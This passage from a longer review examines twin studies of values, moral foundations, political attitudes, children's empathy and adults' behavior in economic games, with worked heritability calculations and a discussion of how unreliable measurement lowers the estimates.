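Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed all published twin studies of values and sorted the results into Schwartz's four groups. They found genetic influences on values and little sign of shared environmental influence. The second finding seems to conflict with theories in which parents pass on values by teaching and example, a possible discrepancy that the paper discusses. It also seems to conflict with the shared-environment estimate (C) of 0.33 for social values in the meta-analysis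 by Polderman and colleagues, but that category includes studies of children and of religious belief.

Research on character strengths such as kindness, fairness and honesty is consistent with Twito and Knafo-Noam's findings. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on the Positive Traits*, a study of 336 middle-aged twins from Minnesota, found significant genetic effects on 21 of 24 strengths and little evidence of shared environmental effects. Genetic influences on ordinary personality traits could account for most, but not all, of the genetic effects on strengths.

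The sample is small, with at most 168 complete pairs among its 336 twins. If 84 pairs were identical and 84 fraternal, with correlations of about 0.40 and 0.20, the standard error would be about 0.27 for A and 0.23 for C. The study could therefore easily have missed a moderate effect of shared environment on any one strength. The finding that 21 of the 24 strengths showed genetic effects is more convincing than any single estimate.

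### The dispute over moral foundations

Twin researchers disagree more openly about moral judgment, mostly over moral foundations theory. In this theory, Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues propose that people judge right and wrong by quick intuitions that come from at least five evolved "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers call care and fairness "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" foundations because they hold groups together. Liberals tend to emphasize care and fairness, while conservatives usually lean toward the binding foundations, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Study shakes foundation of morals' role in political ideology*.

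*Future of nature, our future* gives examples of the two kinds of questions in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. "Relevance" questions ask how much a consideration matters when someone makes a moral decision, for example "Whether or not someone acted unfairly." "Judgment" questions ask people to agree or disagree with a statement such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed."

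Smith, Alford and colleagues tested the theory in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017), surveying Australian twins around 2008 and again around 2010. They reasoned that if moral foundations are built-in dispositions that shape political views, people's scores should be stable and at least partly heritable, and changes in the scores should predict changes in political attitudes. Instead, individuals' scores changed substantially between the surveys, these changes did little to explain changes in political attitudes, and there was little evidence that the scores were heritable. Several of the researchers had previously argued that political attitudes are heritable, so general skepticism about genes cannot explain their conclusion.

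Haidt had reviewed an earlier draft for another journal in 2014, and he published his signed review in a 2016 blog post, *Are moral foundations heritable?* He praised the design but argued that the first survey had barely measured moral foundations. It used ten questions, two per foundation, all of them relevance questions, which less educated participants find harder. Three were so weak that Haidt's group had dropped them from its own questionnaire. To show how much this matters, he compared different versions of the questionnaire in a dataset of 28,596 people, mostly Americans.

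| Version | Questions per foundation | Average reliability (alpha) | Average correlation with political ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full questionnaire | 6 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Short form | 4 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Ten questions in the 2008 survey | 2 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

Someone whose morals never changed between 2008 and 2010 could still get quite different scores, because the scores were unreliable. The expected correlation between two imperfect measurements of the same thing is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.53 and 0.71, the limit is about 0.61. Ideology, which Smith and colleagues measured with 23 questions, would seem more stable simply because they measured it better.

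The team had defended its ten questions by showing that scores on them correlated with short-form scores at 0.73 to 0.88. Haidt replied that the short form contains the same questions. He generated four columns of random numbers and found that the average of two columns correlated at 0.74 with the average of all four. The theoretical correlation is the square root of one half, about 0.71. The lowest of the team's correlations are therefore no better than random numbers would produce, although 0.88 is clearly better.

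Haidt's objections apply much less to the 2010 survey, which used a 20-question form. He concluded that the data provide no evidence about stability and little about heritability. He also argued that moral foundations would be very unusual if they were not heritable, since nearly every other aspect of personality is heritable.

Two members of the team, Smith and Hatemi, responded in *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (2020) with a new analysis that they deliberately biased toward finding heritability. They ignored the five-foundation structure and sex differences. They also dropped every question on which fraternal twins were at least as similar as identical twins, which guarantees that the analysis will find some heritability. They still found an A of only 0.12 to 0.14 with the ten questions and 0.23 to 0.24 with the 20. Models without genetic influences fit the data equally well.

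These figures leave limited room for Haidt's explanation. Measurement error lowers A in proportion to reliability, so dividing the observed A by the reliability gives an estimate of the underlying trait's heritability. With Haidt's reliabilities, this is about 0.25 for the ten questions and 0.33 for the 20. Both estimates are on the high side, because Smith and Hatemi selected their questions to favor genetic influence and pooling questions across foundations probably made their scores more reliable than Haidt's.

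Models without genes fit equally well, but this is weaker evidence against genetic influence than it seems. With an A of 0.24 and no shared environment, the correlations for identical and fraternal twins differ by only 0.12. A difference that small reaches twice its standard error only with roughly 500 pairs of each type. In smaller samples, a model without genes will often not be rejected even when genes matter.

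German researchers found intermediate results. They estimated the sources of variation in each foundation from 102 identical and 171 fraternal twin pairs, using a method that separates the underlying trait from measurement error. Some of the smaller shares in the table follow from the others, since the three must add up to 1.

| Foundation | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
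| Fairness | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Loyalty | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Authority | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Purity | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Genes seem to matter most for care and fairness, and the home for the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity). That would make sense if families and churches teach loyalty, obedience and purity as explicit rules. But with so few pairs, the standard error for purity is at least 0.19 for the genetic estimate (A) and at least 0.14 for the shared-environment estimate (C). The overall contrast between the individualizing and binding foundations is more credible than any single estimate, but it also needs replication.

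Smith and colleagues' finding of little heritability did not hold up in the largest analysis. Zakharin and Bates (2022), in *Testing heritability of moral foundations*, reanalyzed the Australian data and added a German twin sample, for a total of 2,020 people. They found significant heritability for two broad factors, one for the individualizing foundations (0.49 in the combined data) and one for the binding foundations (0.66). Since their first study used the same Australian twins as Smith and colleagues, most of the disagreement must come from the statistical model.

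### Why common factors are more heritable than scores

A common-factor model assumes that each answer reflects something the questions all measure, plus something specific to that question, including error. For question *i*, with F for the common factor and λ for how strongly the question reflects it:

answer *i* = λ*i* × F + specific part *i*

If the answers and F are scaled to have a variance of 1, one person's answers to questions 1 and 2 correlate at λ1 × λ2, because they have only F in common. Now compare one twin's answer to question 1 with the *other* twin's answer to question 2. If r(F) is the twins' correlation on the common factor, these answers correlate at λ1 × λ2 × r(F). Dividing one correlation by the other cancels the λs:

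r(F) = correlation across twins and questions / correlation across questions in one person

Suppose that people's answers to two questions about fairness correlate at 0.40. One twin's answer to the first question correlates with the other twin's answer to the second at 0.20 for identical pairs and 0.10 for fraternal pairs. The twins' correlations on the common factor are then 0.20/0.40 = 0.50 for identical pairs and 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 for fraternal pairs, and Falconer's equations give a heritability of 0.50.

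Answers to the individual questions look much less heritable. If everything specific to a question is random error, identical twins' answers to the same question also correlate at only 0.20 and fraternal twins' at 0.10, which gives a heritability of 0.20. Adding each person's two answers cancels some of the error, and the heritability of the sum is 0.29. All three heritabilities are correct and come from the same data, but they describe one answer, the sum of two answers, and whatever the questions have in common.

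The factor's heritability is the relevant figure for a claim about people's underlying moral concerns, but it is misleading as a prediction of how similar twins' scores will be. The method also removes not only error but real influences that are specific to one question. Suppose a third question asks about fairness in taxation, and opinions about taxes depend heavily on the home people grew up in. If that influence affects only the tax question, it doesn't appear in the factor's C, even though it may strongly affect what people believe.

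A common factor may also reflect how people use rating scales rather than their morality. Haidt notes that some people rate every consideration as highly relevant, while others rate everything near the middle. In a nationally representative American sample, the relevance questions had a combined alpha of 0.89, although they are supposed to measure five different things. If the tendency to give high ratings is heritable, it could appear in a common-factor model as heritable moral concern. Zakharin and Bates's model also needed a general factor in addition to the two broad ones. This factor had a heritability of 0.40 and might reflect a broad concern with morality, or partly a tendency to give high ratings. Their earlier paper, *Remapping the foundations of morality* (2021), calls a similar factor "general/acquiescence," acquiescence being the tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire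 says.

That paper also found, in five studies with 11,496 participants, that the questionnaire doesn't measure five foundations well. None of the previously proposed models fit the data. The results supported care and fairness as foundations, but loyalty split into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and purity split from sanctity.

The evidence that broad moral concerns are heritable is stronger than the evidence that they are not. Zakharin and Bates had more data and dealt with measurement error directly, while the negative result came from scores too crude to detect a moderate effect reliably. How heritable the concerns are is less certain. Estimates run from about 0.25, after the rough correction above, to 0.66, and the higher ones depend on how much of a common factor actually reflects moral concerns. The evidence that each of the five foundations is separately heritable is weak.

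These findings do not settle whether the foundations are innate. According to Haidt's review, the 2014 draft said the obvious inference was that people have no innate moral value systems, or at least that the questionnaire fails to capture them. Low heritability cannot show that people lack innate moral value systems, because a trait that everyone shares adds nothing to heritability.

### Moral dilemmas, utilitarian judgment and injustice

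Smith and Hatemi's 2020 paper was mainly about a different way of measuring moral judgment, which is to present people with dilemmas instead of asking which considerations matter to them. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop it is to push a man in front of it. Dual-process theory explains people's answers as a conflict between a quick emotional aversion to causing harm and slower reasoning about consequences.

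Smith and Hatemi had found little genetic influence on moral foundations, but when they used such dilemmas to measure moral judgment, they found consistent and significant heritability. They concluded that only some measures capture the genetically influenced parts of moral decision-making. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot show whether the results differ because the instruments measure different things or because one is more precise.

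Utilitarians think the right act is the one that does the most good for everyone. Smith and Hatemi cite research by Kahane and colleagues in which agreeing to sacrifice one person for five had little to do with other utilitarian beliefs. Timothy Bates, the psychologist who worked with Zakharin, has since studied the two sides of utilitarianism separately in Australian twins. One is impartial beneficence, the view that everyone's well-being matters equally, and the other is instrumental harm, the acceptance of harming some people to help more. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* gives a heritability of 0.58 for impartial beneficence and 0.42 for instrumental harm, with minimal evidence that shared environment mattered.

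The genetic influences on the two were largely separate, so people who are genetically inclined to care about everyone's welfare are not necessarily inclined to accept harm for the greater good. The heritability of 0.52 that Bates found for utilitarianism overall isn't evidence of a heritable inclination toward utilitarianism as such, because adding up two unrelated traits would give a similar figure. If two traits are unrelated and vary equally, the heritability of their sum is the average of their heritabilities, here 0.50.

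People may object to unfairness on principle or only when they lose by it. In *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations*, Eftedal, Kleppestø and colleagues (2022) tried to distinguish these motives in 312 identical and 298 fraternal twin pairs. They asked how strongly people perceive injustice from different positions, including those of victim and observer. A principled person should respond consistently whether they stand to gain or lose, while an opportunist should mainly notice injustice that hurts them. The researchers concluded that the two motives are separate and both heritable. A single score for "sense of justice" would therefore combine a moral trait with a selfish one, and its heritability would not show which one twins share.

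### Political attitudes

Twin studies of political attitudes go back to the 1970s, but most political scientists paid little attention until Alford, Funk and Hibbing published *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* in 2005. They relied mainly on a large survey of American twins from the 1980s. Participants saw 28 short phrases, such as "school prayer" and "death penalty," and said whether they agreed, disagreed or were uncertain.

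Identical twins' views on school prayer correlated at 0.66 and fraternal twins' at 0.46. Falconer's equations give an A of 0.40 and a C of 0.26, so the home mattered, but less than genes. The next table gives the averages for the 28 topics and the results for an overall index of conservatism and for party identification, meaning whether people considered themselves Republicans or Democrats.

| Measure | A | C | E |
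|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 28 separate topics | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Overall index of conservatism | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Party identification | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The index has a higher A and C than the average topic because combining 28 answers cancels much of the error in single answers. E falls from 0.53 to 0.35, so at least a third of the apparent effect of individual experience on single answers is error or opinion specific to one topic.

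The shared home explains three times as much of the variance in party identification as genes do, the opposite of the pattern for opinions. Children can learn that theirs is a Democratic family long before they have views on property taxes, and they may keep the label even if their opinions move away from the party's. Genes may incline a person toward order or novelty, but people have to learn which party stands for order, since that depends on the country and the decade, and twins raised together learn the same answer.

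Later research supports the finding about attitudes. Hatemi, Medland and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic Influences on Political Ideologies*, combined nine studies from five democracies, covering more than 12,000 twin pairs over four decades. They found genetic influence in every country and period, and on every measure of ideology except a question that used the phrase "Left-Right." Like a party name, that phrase is a label, and people may not agree on what it means. Most researchers in the field now accept that political attitudes are moderately heritable in adults, though heritability depends on age, and C is much larger before people leave home.

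Researchers have also looked for more general dispositions behind the opinions. Right-wing authoritarianism is a readiness to obey established authorities and punish people who break with convention, and social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups ranking above others. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, a study of twins and their families, found no difference in total genetic variance between the two. Relatives resembled each other more in authoritarianism than in social dominance orientation because of the environment that parents provide.

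Lewis studied favoritism toward people of one's own religion, ethnicity or race. One set of genetic influences affected all three kinds, which suggests a general inclination to favor insiders, and others were specific to each. Lewis also found that genetic influences on two nonreligious traits, the need to belong to a community and the need for certainty about existence, accounted for all of the heritability of religious belief. The twins in this sample who were genetically inclined to be religious seem to have been inclined to feel needs that religion can meet, and the result doesn't imply genes for any particular creed.

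## Helping and sharing observed in experiments with twins

Questionnaires record how parents, teachers or the twins themselves believe the twins behave. A few research groups have instead put twins in situations where they can comfort someone, help, share or give up money, and recorded what they did. This keeps people's rating habits from affecting the data. But an experiment usually captures only a few minutes of behavior, which may not be typical.

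### Staged injuries

Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues (2008), in *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy*, observed 409 pairs of toddlers in Colorado, 230 identical and 179 fraternal, up to four times between the ages of 14 and 36 months. At home, a visiting examiner pretended to close her finger in a suitcase, and the mother pretended to hurt her knee as she got up from the floor. In the laboratory one to three weeks later, the mother caught her finger in a clipboard and the examiner bumped into a chair. Each adult rubbed the sore spot, grimaced and made pained sounds for 30 seconds, then recovered over another 30. They avoided eye contact because it might have prompted a reaction. The other twin was out of the room.

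Observers watched the videotapes and rated each child's empathic concern from 1 (no sign) to 4 (sustained sadness in the face or voice). As a measure of cognitive empathy, they rated "hypothesis testing," the child's attempts to work out what had happened. They also noted whether the child did anything prosocial. Different observers scored the two twins in each pair, and neither knew whether the twins were identical, so a belief that identical twins behave alike could not affect the scores.

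Observers who scored the same tape agreed closely, with correlations of 0.87 for concern and 0.79 for hypothesis testing. The children were much less consistent. Their concern for their mothers at home correlated at only 0.24 with their concern for them in the laboratory, and the corresponding correlation for the examiner was 0.16. Raters found 95% of the mothers' performances and nearly all of the examiners' credible, so bad acting probably doesn't explain the inconsistency. A toddler who is tired or absorbed in a toy may ignore an injury that would have upset her a week earlier.

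Knafo and colleagues found that genetic influence on empathy increased between 14 and 36 months while the influence of the shared environment decreased. More empathic toddlers were also more prosocial, but mainly for environmental reasons. This differs from the Israeli mothers' ratings of seven-year-olds, in which one largely genetic factor linked empathic concern, sharing and helping. The difference might be due to age, or to the mothers' general impressions of each child, which can't influence an observer who has never met the family.

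The evidence for genetic influence on toddlers' empathy is mixed. Volbrecht and colleagues (2007, summarized by Knafo and colleagues) observed twins aged 19 to 25 months. They estimated heritability at 0.40 for hypothesis testing and 0.30 for empathic concern toward the mother, but a model with no genetic influence on empathic concern fit the data better.

### Helping when asked and without being asked

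*Heritability of children's prosocial behavior and differential susceptibility to parenting* (Knafo, Israel and Ebstein, 2011) distinguishes compliant prosocial behavior, which follows a request, from self-initiated prosocial behavior, which is unprompted. The distinction matters because a child who hands over a toy on request may just be obedient. The researchers observed both kinds of behavior in 168 twin pairs with an average age of 44 months and also asked the mothers to rate the children.

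Genetic differences accounted for 34% to 53% of the variance in both kinds of observed behavior, depending on the measure. Non-shared environment and error accounted for the rest. The heritability of the mothers' ratings fell in the same range, so it differed from that of observed behavior by at most 19 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 168 pairs.

Mothers' warmth, negativity and unexplained punishment did not correlate significantly with the children's prosocial behavior. Some correlations appeared among children with one variant of a dopamine receptor gene. For example, carriers whose mothers punished them without explanation showed more self-initiated prosocial behavior. That is hard to explain, and dividing 167 children into subgroups can easily produce such a result by chance.

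In *Genetic and environmental contributions to children's prosocial behavior*, Knafo-Noam, Vertsberger and Israel (2018) reanalyzed experimental data on twins aged three and a half. Overlapping genetic factors influenced sharing and comforting, while the link between helping and comforting was environmental. Kindness at this age therefore doesn't look like a single inherited trait, at least when researchers observe children instead of asking their mothers.

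### Games for real money

With adults, researchers mostly use games that economists designed to study fairness and cooperation:

- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other accepts, both get their shares, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything.
- In the trust game, the first player can send money to the second, and the experimenter multiplies it on the way. The second player decides how much to return. The amount sent measures trust, and the amount returned measures trustworthiness.
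- In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has no say.
- In the public goods game, each member of a group can put money into a common pool, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among all the members, including those who put in nothing.

A purely selfish responder in the ultimatum game would accept any offer above zero, so refusing one means giving up money to punish unfairness. Wallace, Cesarini and colleagues (2007), in *Heritability of ultimatum game responder behavior*, had Swedish twins play for real money. Genetic differences explained a little over 40% of the variation in responders' decisions, and the shared environment explained very little. Reuter, Felten and colleagues (2013) report in *The influence of dopaminergic gene variants on decision making* that the 2007 study found no genetic influence on proposers' offers. This may be because an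 offer depends on both generosity and a guess about what the other player will refuse.

Cesarini and other economists followed in 2008 with trust games in Sweden and the United States. Their next study, *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking* (Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues, 2009), estimated heritability at about 20% for giving and risk taking. *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* (Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues, 2015) cites a higher figure, 31%, for the giving task, a modified dictator game. The two figures may come from different models, one that includes shared environment (C) and one that doesn't.

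Hiraishi and colleagues ran what they believed was the first classical twin study of a social dilemma, in which each person gains by letting others do the work but everyone loses if all do so. In their first experiment, members of the Keio Twin Study came to a university campus and played in anonymous groups of four. Each player had 20 points, worth about 20 US cents apiece, and could contribute them to a shared pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all four contributed everything, each ended up with 32 points. A player who kept everything when the other three contributed fully ended up with 44, while the others ended up with 24.

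The twins first decided how much to contribute without knowing what the others would do. Then they decided how much they would contribute if the others gave an average of 1 point, 2 points and so on up to 20. The second experiment ran on the web, with the pool doubled.

The table gives the estimates for all the games. Hiraishi and colleagues report A and E for the trust games, and C is the share of variance that remains.

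| Decision | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, accepting or refusing | 0.42 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Trust, United States | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Trust, Sweden | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Trustworthiness, United States | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Trustworthiness, Sweden | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Dictator game, giving | 0.31 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Public goods on campus, others' gifts unknown | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
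| Public goods on campus, others give most | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Public goods on the web, others' gifts unknown | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Public goods on the web, others give most | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

The public goods figures are the weakest. The campus analysis used 98 identical and 29 fraternal pairs, the web analysis used 64 and 22, and some twins were in both. When the twins on campus did not know what others would give, identical twins correlated at 0.05 and fraternal twins at −0.45. The negative correlation must be largely chance. The statistical model also doesn't allow negative shares of variance, so its average estimate of A would be above zero even if genes had no effect.

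### How an unreliable measure lowers heritability

Most of these estimates are well below those from questionnaires, which are around 0.50 for adults' altruism. The Keio Twin Study provides the closest comparison, because its register was used for both questionnaires and experiments. Ando and Kawamoto found a heritability of 0.51 for the general factor behind self-reported altruism, while the public goods estimates range from 0.06 to 0.26.

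A single act is a poor measure of a person's usual behavior. Suppose each score in an experiment is the sum of a stable tendency and chance influences, such as a distraction or a misread instruction. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the stable tendency.

Let the reliability be 0.40 and the heritability of the stable tendency 0.50. Of every 100 units of variance in the scores, 40 are then stable differences between people and 60 are chance. Half of the stable part, 20 units, is genetic. The 60 units of chance go into E, so a researcher who sees only the scores finds a heritability of 20/100 = 0.20 instead of 0.50. This is the relation behind the correction of the moral foundations scores:

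observed A = reliability × true A

If shared environment has no effect, chance variation lowers the correlation between identical twins' scores from 0.50 to 0.20, and between fraternal twins' scores from 0.25 to 0.10. With chance variation, the gap between the two correlations reaches twice its standard error only with about 760 pairs of each type, compared with about 90 without it.

Unreliable measurement also lowers the estimate of C. A true C of 0.20 would appear as 0.08, which most experiments would be too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Cesarini told MIT News (2007) that genetic influences seemed "a much more important source of variation" in ultimatum play than upbringing. He may be right, but a modest effect of upbringing can go undetected when the measure is noisy.

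Averaging several acts cancels some of the chance, just as adding up several answers does in a questionnaire. If a researcher adds up the scores for *k* acts, the variance from the stable tendency grows by a factor of *k*², and the variance from chance only by a factor of *k*. With ρ for the reliability of one act,

reliability of *k* acts = *k*ρ / (*k*ρ + 1 − ρ)

| Acts averaged | Reliability | Heritability a researcher would find |
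|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.43 |

A questionnaire works somewhat like the bottom row, because someone who says how often she has given money to strangers is summarizing years of occasions, though memory and vanity may distort the summary. Knafo-Noam and colleagues note that in other research, too, different prosocial acts don't always correlate with one another, but their sum relates substantially to people's values.

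The reliabilities in these experiments are low enough to matter. In Colorado, the correlation of 0.24 between home and laboratory gives the average of the two a reliability of 0.39, almost exactly the value in the example. The high agreement between observers doesn't raise this reliability, because it only means they scored the tapes accurately.

Seventy-three people took part in both public goods experiments, which were about three years apart. The amounts they contributed without knowing what others would give had a correlation of 0.24 between the two experiments. With that reliability, a true heritability of 0.50 would produce an estimate of 0.12. The two experiments' estimates were 0.06 and 0.22. Hiraishi and colleagues treat the 0.24 correlation as a rough upper limit on heritability and conclude that unreliable measurement partly explains their low estimates.

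However, the correction is very uncertain. The correlation of 0.24 has a standard error of about 0.11, the rules changed between the experiments, and people's generosity may have changed over the three years. Dividing the two estimates by 0.24 gives corrected heritabilities of 0.25 and 0.92, so the data are compatible with the questionnaire figure of 0.51 and with a wide range of other values.

Jin, Zheng and colleagues (2024) provide a more direct test in *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis* by measuring each person many times. They had 93 pairs of young Chinese twins respond to 48 ultimatum offers each, ranging from 4% to 50% of the money. From each person's refusals, they estimated what size of offer the person first considered fair and how quickly that standard changed as new offers came in.

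The initial standard had a heritability of 0.41, almost the same as the Swedish figure. If noise in single decisions were the only thing lowering the estimates, using 48 decisions might have given a higher one. But with 48 identical and 45 fraternal pairs, Falconer's equations give a standard error of almost 0.4, so a true value of 0.60 would not be surprising. All 48 decisions also came from one session, so averaging them reduced the effect of momentary slips but not of the person's mood that day.

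### Exaggerating raters and different traits

*Parental and Genetic Contributions to Prosocial Behavior During Childhood*, a review, reports larger genetic effects in parents' questionnaires than in observations of children. This gap could arise because observations are unreliable or because mothers exaggerate how alike identical twins are. Exaggeration may add to the gap in children, but it is probably not the main cause, because adult twins rate themselves and the gap between questionnaires and games is at least as wide for them. Observing the same children on ten different days would be a good test of unreliability, since the gap should mostly close if that is the explanation.

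Experiments and questionnaires may also measure different traits. Refusing an unfair offer takes a willingness to punish, which a kind person may lack. Sending money in a trust game takes some tolerance for risk. Contributing to a common pool requires understanding the rules, and Hiraishi and colleagues excluded 21 of their 317 campus participants for needing too much help with the rules. A questionnaire item about how often someone has looked after a sick relative doesn't test any of these things.

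Contributions to the pool also depend on what people expect from others. In the web experiment, 44% of the twins gave more as the others gave more, and 25% never gave anything. The heritability of contributions rose from 0.16 when the others gave little to 0.26 when they gave a lot. Hiraishi and colleagues suggest that natural selection has maintained genes for cooperating with cooperators. However, the uncertainty intervals around these estimates overlap almost entirely, so the rise may be due to chance.

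They then used the twins' answers from the web experiment to simulate longer games, in which players respond to what the others did in the previous round. In a single round, players' willingness to contribute without knowing what the others would do correlated at −0.97 with their earnings. Over 100 rounds the correlation was 0.34, because generous players led the others to contribute. The heritability of earnings varied between 0.15 and 0.30 depending on the number of rounds, although every simulation used the same people and the same answers.

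## Twins followed over years and the sources of stability

Among the Keio twins who played the public goods game twice, about three years apart, people's first and second contributions correlated at only 0.24. Psychologists call a correlation between the same people's scores at two times the stability of a trait. It measures how well people keep their rank, so if everyone became more generous by the same amount, the stability would be 1.

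Stability and heritability are separate properties. Suppose the heritability of kindness is 0.50 at age 10 and again at age 30. The kindest children may have become the kindest adults, or their ranking may have changed completely because different genes matter at 30 than at 10. A trait with a heritability of zero could also be perfectly stable if early experiences had permanent effects. To find out why a person's values last, researchers have to measure the same twins more than once.

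### How repeated measurement divides stability

Researchers divide stability into parts the same way they divide the link between a parent's harshness and a child's kindness, except that they use one trait at two ages instead of two traits at one age. They correlate one twin's earlier score with the *other* twin's later score, and twice the gap between the identical and fraternal correlations gives a, the part of stability that comes from genes. The rest divides into c, the part from shared environment, and e, the part from non-shared environment.

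Suppose people's kindness at 20 correlates at 0.60 with their kindness at 30. Suppose also that one identical twin's score at 20 correlates at 0.40 with the other's score at 30, and that for fraternal twins this correlation is 0.20. Then genes (a) contribute 0.40 of the 0.60, shared environment (c) contributes nothing, and nonshared environment (e) contributes 0.20, so genes account for two thirds of the stability.

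The size of a depends on how heritable the trait is at each age, and on how far the same genetic influences are at work at both ages. The genetic correlation, rA, measures this overlap:

a = √(A at first age) × rA × √(A at second age)

Briley and Tucker-Drob (2014), in *Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development*, give an example with the same total of 0.60 and a heritability of 0.50 at both ages. If a is 0.40, the genetic correlation must be 0.80. People's DNA is the same at both ages, but its effect on the trait may differ, for example if some genes become active only at puberty.

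Random measurement error lowers stability but cannot produce it, because an error on one occasion does not recur on the next. If e is above zero, something must have made twins from the same home differ for years. It could be a marriage or a job, but it could also be one twin's lasting habit of answering questionnaires modestly.

### Kindness and empathy in early childhood

British parents in TEDS rated the same children's prosocial behavior repeatedly. Between ages 2 and 7, heritability rose from 0.32 to 0.61 while the shared-environment share (C) fell from 0.47 to 0.03, so the nonshared-environment share (E) rose from 0.21 to 0.36.

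These figures limit what each source can contribute to stability. If the same shared influences were at work at 2 and at 7, c would reach its maximum of √0.47 × √0.03, or about 0.12. The maximum for genes is 0.44. So the home that twins share can explain little of why kind toddlers are still kind at 7, at least as their parents rate them.

According to *Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood*, genes account for both continuity and change, while non-shared environment contributes mainly to change. Genetic influence on change means that identical twins rose or fell in the ranking together more than fraternal twins did. Some of the genetic influences on kindness at 7 were therefore weaker or absent at 2. A later monograph, *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, summarizes the result as genes explaining continuity and environment explaining change, which omits the genetic contribution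 to change.

In the Colorado experiments with staged injuries, genes also contributed to continuity and change in toddlers' empathy, but Knafo and colleagues found that shared environment contributed to stability as well. The two results are compatible, because the Colorado children were no older than three, and shared environment seems to explain much more of the variation at that age than at seven.

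### Political attitudes before and after leaving home

Political attitudes show a similar shift much later in life. According to *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (2009), family and other shared influences are important in adolescence but diminish around the time people leave home, while genetic influence grows. This somewhat resembles political scientists' impressionable years model, in which attitudes form in youth and then harden.

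German twins show the same trend. Hufer, Kornadt and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic and Environmental Variation in Political Orientation in Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, compared two age groups using data from twins and their families. At an earlier conference, Hufer and colleagues had presented an analysis of how close participants felt to eight German parties, arranged from left to right. Genetic effects increased with age, while the effect of shared environment was small and tended to decrease. Parents also had a direct, non-genetic effect. In *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation*, Kornadt, Hufer and colleagues found that genetic effects on young people's participation were mostly larger in young adulthood, and that shared environment was significant in adolescence.

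Comparing age groups can tell us about heritability, but not whether a conservative 17-year-old is still conservative at 27, or why. To study this, Rasmussen, Weinschenk and colleagues, in *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes*, surveyed 2,471 twins three times over ten years. They used a growth model, which estimates each person's starting level and rate of change, so that they could apply the twin method to the two estimates separately.

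Both genes and environment helped explain the stability of social and economic ideology. According to PsyPost's *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*, the researchers concluded that genes affect people's starting values but not how those values change. Only shared environment explained changes in social ideology, while both shared and non-shared environment explained changes in economic ideology.

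Adult twins who no longer live together still change in similar ways because of a shared environment. The researchers mention socialization and peer groups as possible reasons. Twins also live through the same elections and recessions at the same age, which could move both of them in the same direction whether or not they are identical.

The finding that genes did not influence change is less certain than the finding that they influenced initial scores. Each person has only three scores, and the difference between two imprecise scores is less precise than either score. This makes it hard to distinguish genetic effects on change from effects of the shared environment.

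### Personality from infancy to old age

The best figures on the sources of stability come from personality research. Briley and Tucker-Drob combined 24 longitudinal studies of 21,057 sibling pairs, nearly all of them twins raised together. Participants were aged 1 to 86, and the average interval between measurements was about five and a half years. Heritability averaged 0.48 and stability averaged 0.55. The genetic correlation was 0.84, so mostly the same genetic influences were at work at both times.

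The table shows the values from their fitted curves for people measured at a given age and again about five and a half years later.

| Age at first measurement | Stability from genes | Stability from environment | Total | Genetic share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 69% |
| 30 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 60% |
| 60 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 55% |

Genes explain most of the stability of personality, and their contribution is nearly constant with age. The environment's contribution grows from almost nothing in early childhood, which is why personality becomes more stable as people get older.

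Psychologists had disagreed about why personality becomes more stable with age. In the five-factor theory of Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, personality matures on a course set by biology, much as height does, so genes should drive the rise in stability. Brent Roberts and others argue that people settle into jobs, relationships and identities, and that these lasting circumstances keep their personalities stable. The results support Roberts on the rise in stability. But the genetic correlation reaches about 1 by age 30 and stays there, as McCrae and Costa would expect. Marriage and work don't seem to introduce new genetic influences.

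The genetic contribution to stability stayed constant even though heritability fell from nearly 0.70 in infancy to about 0.40 in adulthood, because genetic effects became more consistent as people aged. The fall in heritability is itself uncertain, since parents and other informants supplied most of the data on young children, while adults rated themselves. When Briley and Tucker-Drob used only self-ratings (from age 9 on), the fall was no longer significant, but the environmental contribution to stability still grew with age.

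The environmental part is also more than measurement error. Non-shared environment accounted for 52% of the variance on average, and for 31% after correcting for unreliable questionnaires. Many of the environment's effects last for years, though they may be hard to trace to particular events. This matters for Turkheimer's conclusion that they are too unsystematic to trace.

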